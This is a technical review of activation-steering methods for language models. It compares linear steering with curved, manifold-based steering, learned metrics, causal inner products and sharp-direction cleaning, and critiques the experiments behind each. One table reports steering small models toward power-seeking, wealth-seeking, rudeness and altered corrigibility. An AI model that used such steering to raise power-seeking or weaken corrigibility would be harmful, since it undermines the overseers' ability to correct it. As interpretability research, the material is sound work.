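The metric pulled back from outputs assigns little or no length to movements that do not affect behaviour. In the two-dimensional toy model, the score of "great" minus the score of "awful" equals the first coordinate minus the second. A step of (1, 1) leaves this difference unchanged, so it has almost no length under the metric. A step of (1, −1) has the same ordinary length but changes the difference by 2, so it is much longer under the metric.

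In the experiments, the researchers followed the fitted curve in one case and searched for activations that matched chosen outputs in the other. The second and third formulas give a common interpretation of these procedures, but the researchers did not use the formulas to calculate shortest paths.

### Differences from ordinary steering

The language-model tasks have very short answers and a simple structure known in advance. To fit the curves for letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues had to supply the order of the answers, and they list this reliance on knowing how the answers relate as a limitation. Nobody has a comparable order for kinds of refusal or degrees of sycophancy. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested such abstract concepts, whose structure may be harder to see in the outputs, and that a curve may not be the right description of them. They also list as limitations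 that they studied only the next token and did not change intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

Both methods also start and end at the same two average activations, so the experiments compare only the paths between them. The path matters for partial steering, where someone wants a result between two extremes. Someone who only wants the answer "Thursday" can substitute the average activation for Thursday directly.

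CAA instead adds αv to the existing activation at every token of the answer. In the circle example, the vector from Monday to Thursday moves an activation at Monday exactly to Thursday, but it moves one at Tuesday to a point 1.76 from the centre, well outside the circle. The experiments did not test such points, because they replaced the activation at a single token with points between two averages. They also did not test large values of α or the accumulation of changes over a long text.

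Linear steering also replaced the whole activation, including any information specific to the question, while curved steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest. The endpoints are therefore the same only within those components, and some of the difference in naturalness could come from how much each method replaced rather than the shape of its path.

### Learning the metric

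In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues repeat the four Llama tasks with a method that does not need labelled averages or a known order. They train a small encoder network to turn each activation into a list of numbers, one for each possible answer, so that ordinary distances between the lists match the Hellinger distances between the model's outputs. The metric is JᵀJ + εI, where J describes how a small step in activation space changes the encoder's list. A numerical search finds the shortest path under this metric. The researchers still have to supply the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week.

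They compared this method with a straight line and with the labelled spline. Their deviation scores appear to be averages along the path, so they can't be compared with the totals above.

| Task (number of answers) | Straight line | Labelled spline | Learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
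| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

In this rerun, both methods changed the same 64 components. The spline was hardly more natural than the straight line on any task, and slightly less natural on months and ages. This supports the suspicion that the curve's earlier advantage came partly from the methods replacing different amounts of the activation.

The rerun is not a clean refutation, because these two methods barely steered the model on some tasks. On the weekday task, a day of the week was the most likely next token at only 4–5% of the points, and both methods ended with the target day as the most likely token for only 29% of the pairs. On the month and age tasks, though, the target was the top answer at the end of every path, and the spline still had no advantage. Oozeer and colleagues also mention using the instruction-tuned Llama, which might explain some of the disagreement.

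Paths based on the learned metric were far more natural than both alternatives on weekdays and months, and they had a stronger effect on the model on every task. At the end of the path, the target's probability was 0.20 on weekdays, compared with 0.05 for the other methods, and 0.78 on ages, compared with 0.14.

However, the learned method replaced all 4,096 coordinates of the activation, while the other two replaced only 64 components. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments have the opposite problem, because only the straight path replaced everything. Oozeer and colleagues also trained encoders on the 64 components and tested 22 combinations of encoder and task, but none steered better than the straight line. The full replacement is evidently necessary for the gain. Only a comparison with a straight path through all 4,096 coordinates could show whether the curve contributes anything, and Oozeer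 and colleagues list this among their next steps.

For weekdays, they checked the encoder against the exact metric, which they computed from how each step would change the output of the remaining layers. The two metrics gave the same scores, and the paths differed by only 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. They take this as confirmation that the encoder is a good substitute. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the results would also agree if neither path had moved far from it.

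#### Why more answers cause problems

On letters and ages, the learned path was less natural than either alternative. On ages, it also passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages, while the spline passed through 95%. Oozeer and colleagues think the learned geometry departs from the model's behaviour as the number of answers grows, although too little training could also be the cause. They add that the other methods may look natural partly because they hardly move the model from its starting point.

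Another possible explanation is that the Hellinger distance cannot exceed 1, however different two outputs are. With the invented outputs from before, where the right answer gets 80% and each neighbour 10%, any two answers more than two steps apart are at this maximum. Such pairs make up a third of the total for weekdays, 64% for months, 82% for letters and 96% for ages. An encoder trained on these distances would place the ages 20, 30 and 60 equally far from one another, so a short path from 20 to 60 would not need to pass near 30.

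Llama's real outputs may overlap more than this, but the pattern fits the results, which get worse as the number of answers grows. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up short distances along the curve, which required knowing the order of the answers.

### Curved steering towards behaviours

*Curveball Steering*, by Raval, Song and colleagues, is closer to how people use steering vectors. It tests eight behaviours and tones, such as power-seeking and rudeness, on two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini.

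#### The ratio of curved to straight distance

The researchers first try to show that the activations for such behaviours lie on curved surfaces. They measure

distortion = distance along the learned surface / straight-line distance

for 500 random pairs of activations per behaviour. In the circle example, this ratio is 1.03 for Monday and Tuesday and 1.38 for Monday and Thursday. On a flat surface it should always be 1. Raval and colleagues find many values well above 1, with different distributions for different behaviours, and conclude that activation space is not flat.

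Their calculation does not support this conclusion, because it measures the two distances in different spaces. They train several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and reconstruct the activation from it. The curved distance is the length of a path after reconstruction, measured in activation space, but the straight distance is measured between the two codes. If the reconstruction only multiplied every code by 3, the surface would be flat, but every ratio of curved to straight distance would be 3. If it stretched some directions more than others, the ratio would also vary between pairs of points, and the surface would still be flat. A sound test would divide the curved distance by the straight distance between the same two points in activation space.

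#### How the method works

Curveball steering uses a polynomial version of principal component analysis, which also includes products of coordinates. For an activation (x, y), the degree-2 version uses x², xy and y² as well as x and y. A straight step in this larger space can correspond to a curved path in the original one.

The method keeps 20 components. It calculates the position z of the current activation in these components, takes a step of size α in the direction ẑ from the average negative example to the average positive one, and converts the result back. If B is the function that converts positions back into activations, the rule is

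h ← h + B(z + αẑ) − B(z)

The rule changes only the part of the activation that the 20 components capture. Because B is curved, the direction and size of the shift depend on h. If B were linear, the shift would be the same for every activation, and the rule would reduce to ordinary steering.

Raval and colleagues first tested the rule on artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere. As they increased the curvature, linear steering pushed points further off the sphere, and at high curvature Curveball steering kept them about three times closer to it. But they increased the curvature by shrinking the sphere, so the same α also became a larger step relative to the sphere's size. In this test they also converted positions back by taking a weighted average of the original points, which keeps the result near the data however large α is. Both choices favoured Curveball steering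 for reasons other than its ability to follow a curve.

#### Results on the two models

For the first four behaviours in the table, the models chose between two prepared answers, and the figures are the largest increases in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the four tones, the models wrote open-ended answers, a language model rated the tone from 0 to 100, and the figures are the increases in that rating.

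| Behaviour or tone | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

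Curveball steering had a larger effect than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons with prepared answers. In open-ended text, Curveball steering increased the ratings more on Phi, by an average of 91 points compared with 80, but less on Llama, by 28 points compared with 49.

The very small linear effects on Phi's prepared answers may be partly due to a poor choice of strength, since the same linear method raised Phi's rating for excitement by 90 points. For linear steering, α measures distance in activation space, while for the other method it measures distance among the polynomial components. If the researchers tried the same range of α for both, they may have tested linear steering only at low strengths.

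Gains on prepared answers may also not carry over to free text. In tests of ordinary CAA, *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found that the sycophancy vector worked as intended in open-ended answers, but the hallucination score rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 whether the hallucination vector pushed towards hallucination or away from it.

Raval and colleagues' explanation for their gains does not strictly require curvature. They sorted the negative examples for corrigibility into clusters and found that each cluster had a different best direction, which a single vector can only average. Curveball steering adjusts the direction automatically, but a set of straight vectors can do this too, as IDEEA does when it chooses a vector for each input. Comparing Curveball steering with such a method would show whether the curve itself helps.

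The size of the shift also adapts, but not always usefully. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, activations further from their positive counterparts tended to get larger shifts, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. For corrigibility on Llama, where linear steering did better, the correlation was −0.42. It was close to zero for most of the tones. The researchers suggest calculating this correlation in advance to decide which method to use.

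### Fluency, diversity and side effects

Raval and colleagues report no scores for fluency, diversity or side effects. They mention response quality among their measures, but for open-ended answers they give only the strength of the tone. A model could score 100 for rudeness while writing incoherently, repeating the same insult every time, or becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. These omissions matter particularly because they picked the largest effects over a range of steering strengths, and strong steering is the most likely to damage the text.

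Oozeer and colleagues did not measure these properties in open-ended text either, since they looked only at next-token probabilities. Their deviation score is somewhat related to fluency, because an unnatural distribution can produce a strange word. But the score covers only one token, and a text can start with a natural word and then get stuck repeating itself.

A direct test would generate long answers with a curved method and with a fixed vector, match the two for their effect on the target behaviour, and compare the damage. The fixed vector should have the usual safeguards, because *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that measures such as a repetition penalty made steered text more fluent without weakening the steering. A curved method would therefore have to improve on a fixed vector with these safeguards, not just on plain addition.

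## Do the failures show that the Euclidean assumption is wrong?

No published experiment has shown that curved steering prevents these failures in ordinary text, but the failures are often used to argue for it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* argues in its introduction that linear steering assumes activation space is Euclidean, and that it often damages fluency, reduces diversity and has unstable off-target effects, which "suggests the assumed Euclidean geometry is inappropriate".

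The middle step is mostly right, although the evidence on diversity is mixed. The other two steps are weaker because "Euclidean" combines three assumptions: that a vector has the same effect from every starting point, that a straight line is the right path, and that ordinary length and angle measure how different two activations are for the model. A failure is evidence against one of these assumptions only if steering relies on it and the failure would be unlikely if the assumption were true.

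### What linear steering relies on

CAA does not rely on ordinary length and angle, as the stretched toy model showed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* makes the general point that computing a difference of means and adding it to an activation requires only affine structure, the relations that are preserved by any invertible stretching, shearing or shifting of the coordinates, such as whether three points lie on a line. The evidence that researchers cite for linear representations, such as cosine similarities, does depend on lengths and angles.

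The effect of steering with a probe's weights depends on how the coordinates are scaled. In the two-dimensional toy model, the score of "great" minus the score of "awful" is the first coordinate minus the second, so a probe for this gap has the weights (1, −1). Adding these weights to an activation raises the gap by 2. If we multiply every first coordinate by ten and adjust the rest of the model to match, the same probe needs the weights (0.1, −1), and adding those raises the gap by only 1.01. The model still gives the same probabilities for every prompt, but the method steers it about half as strongly. A difference of means avoids this problem, which may be one reason why Li and colleagues got better results from differences of means than from their probes' directions.

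CAA relies on a vector having a similar effect from different starting points, and anti-steerable examples show that it often doesn't. But this doesn't show that the space is curved. Suppose the strength of a behaviour is the product of an activation's two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) then strengthens the behaviour from (2, 3), where the product rises from 6 to 9, and weakens it from (2, −3), where the product falls from −6 to −9. The effects differ because the function is nonlinear, even though the plane is flat. Anti-steerable examples are therefore evidence that the later layers respond nonlinearly, which we already knew from how transformers work.

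### Damage in a flat model

In the simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, token scores are a linear function of the activation, and steering moves the activation along a straight line. Activation space is flat in this model, yet steering still raises cross-entropy, and strong steering concentrates the probability on a few tokens. So some loss of quality and diversity can occur without curvature. This objection is an inference from the theory, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues don't discuss whether activation space is curved. The theory also doesn't quantify how much of the damage in a real transformer has this cause.

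Off-target effects can arise in the same way. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, study steering at the last layer, where scores are linear. Suppose that "He is my" continues with "father" 60% of the time, "mother" 10% and "friend" 30%. A vector raises the score of "mother", lowers that of "father" by the same amount and leaves that of "friend" unchanged. Halfway to the strength at which "father" and "mother" swap probabilities, they have 31% each and "friend" has 38%. At the full strength, "friend" is back at 30%. The probability of "friend" rises and then falls because the combined weight of the other two words falls and then recovers.

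Park, Nief and colleagues found this kind of leakage in Gemma 3 4B. When they steered verbs towards the third person, from "maintain" to "maintains", unrelated words such as "to" temporarily gained a lot of probability. Their alternative, dual steering, reaches a given value of the probe while changing the output distribution as little as possible, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, it would pass through 35% for "father", 35% for "mother" and 30% for "friend". Dual steering preserved unrelated outputs better than plain addition in both Gemma and MetaCLIP 2, a model that matches images with text.

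Adding a difference of mean activations often kept the total probability of the word pairs steady, so little of it leaked to other words, although the ranking of those other words could still change. Some of the leakage therefore comes from a poor choice of vector rather than from vector addition itself.

Defenders of the geometric argument can reply that the simplified model leaves out the most striking failures. It does not cover jumps between concepts, such as those Wurgaft and colleagues saw on straight paths between days of the week. It also cannot explain why a vector helps on one prompt and backfires on another, because in the model the vector changes the difference between two given tokens' scores by the same amount after every prompt.

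The point about prompts is correct, and explaining those failures requires nonlinear later layers, as in the product example. The point about jumps is less secure, because jumps can also occur when scores are linear. In that case, each token's score halfway between two activations is the average of its scores at the two ends, so its probability there is proportional to √(pq), where p and q are its probabilities at the ends.

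Suppose the Monday activation gives 78% to Monday, 9.3% each to Sunday and Tuesday, 0.1% to each of the other four days, and 3% to an unrelated word. The Thursday activation gives the same pattern centred on Thursday. These are the probabilities at the two ends and in the middle:

| Next word | Monday activation | Halfway | Thursday activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 78% | 22% | 0.1% |
| Tuesday | 9.3% | 8% | 0.1% |
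| Wednesday | 0.1% | 8% | 9.3% |
| Thursday | 0.1% | 22% | 78% |
| Unrelated word | 3% | 24% | 3% |

The most likely day changes directly from Monday to Thursday, and near the middle the unrelated word is more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues reported both effects. The calculation doesn't prove that their results have this cause, because they steered at layer 28 and the layers after it are not linear. But it means that jumps alone are not evidence against a flat space.

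A curved path would still do better in this example, because it passes through the activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which produce natural outputs. So curved paths can do better even if the space is flat.

### A curved set or a curved space?

The activations for the days of the week can lie along a circle in a Euclidean space, just as a circle can be drawn on a flat sheet of paper. If so, steering should stay near the circle, but it doesn't need a new measure of distance. The claim that the space itself is not Euclidean is stronger. It means that, wherever the natural activations lie, two pairs of activations can be the same Euclidean distance apart, yet moving between one pair can change the model's output much more than moving between the other.

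The density-based metric in the manifold paper obscures this difference because it treats steps through regions with few natural activations as longer, which turns a fact about where activations lie into a measure of distance. But we could get the same path by following the fitted curve and measuring ordinary distance along it. Wurgaft and colleagues computed distances along their activation curve this way, adding up ordinary distances between nearby points. The close match they found with distances between outputs is evidence for a curved set of activations. If anything, it suggests that ordinary distance works well over short steps.

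The further claim is true, but for a reason that has little to do with the failures. If distance should reflect how much the output changes, ordinary distance is wrong in every softmax model, and we can know this before steering anything. In the toy model, the same step makes "great" much more likely from one starting point and hardly changes its probability from another.

It is possible to reject ordinary distance and still use straight lines. The geometry that Park, Nief and colleagues propose has two natural kinds of straight path between activations. The first is the ordinary line, which favours outputs that fit both ends. The second averages the two output distributions, so it keeps the outputs of both. They tried both paths on MetaCLIP 2 with the texts "a black dog" and "a white dog". Halfway along the ordinary line, a picture of a black-and-white dog became much more likely than at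 either end, while pictures of all-black and all-white dogs became less likely. Halfway along the second path, the model spread its probability over pictures that fit either text. The better path depends on whether the goal is a single output that combines both concepts or a range of outputs that each fit at least one.

### Concepts as directions, without ordinary angles

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023; published at a conference in 2024) predicts that steering doesn't change unrelated concepts. It also shows that we can treat concepts as directions without relying on ordinary angles. Many different choices of coordinates give the same probabilities, so training doesn't single out an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one of many such rules.

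To choose one, they look at which concepts can vary independently. A word can be English or French and, separately, male or female, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". They call such concepts causally separable. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word that has changed from English to French cannot also have changed to Russian. A causal inner product is one that puts separable concepts at right angles:

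⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb = 0

Here a and b are the directions of two separable concepts among the token vectors, and M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length.

Suppose the token vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". A token's score is its dot product with the activation. The direction from male to female is (1, 0), and the direction from English to French is (1, 1). The Euclidean angle between them is 45 degrees. The last two columns of the table show how much each word's score rises when we add a vector to the activation.

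| Word | Token vector | Adding (1, 0) | Adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

Adding the gender direction favours the female words but also the French ones. The gender and language directions are at right angles under the inner product defined by the matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying the gender direction by M gives (1, −1), and adding this vector favours "queen" over "king" and "reine" over "roi" without favouring either language.

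Park, Choe and Veitch prove that a causal inner product converts between the two kinds of direction in this way if there are enough separable concepts. Steering still moves activations along a straight line by adding a fixed vector, and it has the same effect on the log-odds from every starting point. So someone can reject Euclidean angles, keep linear steering, and attribute its off-target effects to badly chosen vectors.

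Finding the right inner product is harder because nobody can list enough concepts to test every pair. Park, Choe and Veitch instead estimate it from the token vectors, assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept reveals little about a separable one. In their tests on Llama 2, the resulting inner product reflected the meanings of concepts. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the right angles reported in this line of work turn up almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The objection is serious because random directions in such large spaces are nearly at right angles anyway, so finding right angles is weak evidence for any particular inner product.

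The theory keeps the odds between "king" and "roi" constant, but Park, Nief and colleagues point out that the probabilities of both words can still change. The leak of probability to "friend" is an example. Both theories apply only to the last layer.

### Usefulness that fades with distance

Xu and colleagues explain the failures without choosing a geometry. Their factor D(α), which shrinks the effect of strong steering, stands for how reliably the later layers decode an activation as it moves away from the set of natural ones. They leave the shape of that set open and define the factor as

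D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−p)

with one set of constants for positive α and another for negative α. The constant α₀ marks where the line crosses the natural set, L sets how far the activation can move before reliability drops, and p sets how steep the drop is.

Steering adds aαD(α) to the log-odds of the target. With a = 1, α₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, this contribution rises from 0.8 at α = 1 to 1.0 at α = 2, then falls to 0.8 at α = 4, so stronger steering eventually reduces the gain. With p = ½, the contribution at the same three strengths is 0.89, 1.41 and 1.79, and it levels off at 2. The same formula can therefore describe a gain that disappears or one that lasts, depending on p.

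This flexibility helps explain the good fit. Across fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors on two models, the fitted curves accounted for 83–99% of the variation in preference (how strongly the model favours the target answer) and 96–99% of the variation in utility (whether it still does the task). The fit is weak evidence that distance is the cause, because the researchers did not measure distance and their formula doesn't quite match their assumption. They assume that reliability falls as steering gets stronger in either direction, but the formula peaks at α₀, which need not be zero.

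If the account is right, the problem is how far steering moves the activation from the natural set. Moving in a straight line is fine as long as the activation stays close to that set, and a well-chosen direction may keep it close for longer. Xu and colleagues' training method, SPLIT, fits this view. It trains a vector to make the target answer more likely than its opposite, while keeping both likely enough that the model still does the task. They tested it on ten AxBench concepts, using the same 0-to-2 score that combines concept, instruction-following and fluency.

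| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| SPLIT vector | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| LoRA trained with SPLIT | 1.64 | 1.64 |

Both steering methods add a fixed vector, so moving activations in a straight line cannot explain why the difference of means did so much worse. The trained vector also matched LoRA, which changes each activation by a different amount. The results cover only ten concepts, but they are a counterexample to the idea that CAA's poor results show a limit of linear steering in general.

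### Directions in which the loss bends sharply

In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) trace the failures to a small part of the steering vector. Their loss is the negative log-probability that an answer starts with a token signalling the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They compute the steering Hessian H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector v, averaged over 12 prompts. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀHu measures how sharply the loss curves along u.

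An approximate search returns 40 directions with their curvatures. The researchers treat the 15 with the largest curvature (ignoring its sign) as sharp, and subtract them from the vector:

v ← v − Σ (v · eᵢ)eᵢ

where e₁ to e₁₅ are the sharp directions, each with a length of 1. They tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The largest curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest, depending on the model, task and layer. The sharp part made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so removing it hardly changed the vector's direction (the cosine stayed above 0.97).

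The cleaned vector nevertheless beat the original CAA vector in all 25 conditions where the models wrote longer answers. In one layer of Mistral, cleaning raised the score for positive sentiment from 0.67 to 0.97. On Llama at α = 3, the original vector produced a divergence of about 19 nats between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, and cleaning cut this by two-thirds to three-quarters. At 19 nats, the original vector was probably far past its useful strength, so comparing each vector at its own best α would be fairer.

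"Curvature" here refers to the loss, not to activation space. Azizi and colleagues split H into a term for how the softmax turns scores into probabilities and a term for the nonlinearity of the later layers. They expect the softmax term to dominate, and it would exist even if the scores were linear in the activations. The analysis also uses ordinary length and angle to decide which directions are sharp. Stretching one coordinate could change which directions count as sharp without changing the model's behaviour.

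Sharpness alone doesn't explain why the removal helps. In the toy model, the loss for "great" bends only along (1, −1), which is also the only direction that changes the choice between "great" and "awful". Removing it from v = (3, 1) leaves (2, 2), which has no effect. Azizi and colleagues argue that, in real models, the effects of sharp directions vary erratically between prompts and so act as noise. As evidence, they report that steering with only the sharp part left the desired token less likely than its opposite on 53–100% of prompts. But random vectors did the same on 60–86% of prompts in most conditions. The measure also doesn't compare the steered model with the unsteered one, so it can't show that the sharp part reversed anything.

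Another possible reason for the improvement is that the cleaning removes the most harmful accidental differences between examples. Each CAA vector came from only 20 pairs, so it contains many such differences. Whatever the reason, the cleaned vector is still fixed and still moves activations along a straight line. If changing so little of it prevents much of the damage, the original failures are stronger evidence about how CAA builds its vectors than about the shape of the space.

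### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations make different predictions, and several are easy to test. If linear scores cause the jumps between days, the output halfway along a straight path should match √(pq), rescaled to sum to 1, where p and q are the output probabilities at the two ends. A large mismatch would mean that the later layers also contribute. This test needs only the kind of outputs that Wurgaft and colleagues already recorded.

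Distance and sharpness could be tested against each other by comparing two vectors that move activations equally far from the natural set, only one of which has a large sharp part. Xu and colleagues would expect both to do about the same damage, whereas Azizi and colleagues would expect the one with the sharp part to do more. The sharp directions had almost no overlap with the directions in which natural activations vary most, so it should be possible to change sharpness without changing distance, and vice versa. Testing cleaned vectors made from hundreds of pairs would also show whether the cleaning does more than remove noise. If the damage comes instead from the extra length of the steered activation, restoring its original length should help, even where that brings it no closer to the natural set.

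If steering fails because activations lie on a curve, a curved method should outperform even the best fixed vector, trained or cleaned, but only for concepts whose activations lie on a curve. If it fails mainly because the vectors are bad, the curved method should have no advantage once the fixed vector is good enough.

The differences between paired examples often point in different directions, which is a warning sign that a vector will steer poorly. The two views also explain this disagreement in different ways. On a curve, the right direction depends on the starting point, so grouping the pairs by their starting activations should make the differences within each group agree much better. If the disagreement is mostly noise, grouping the pairs should have little effect.
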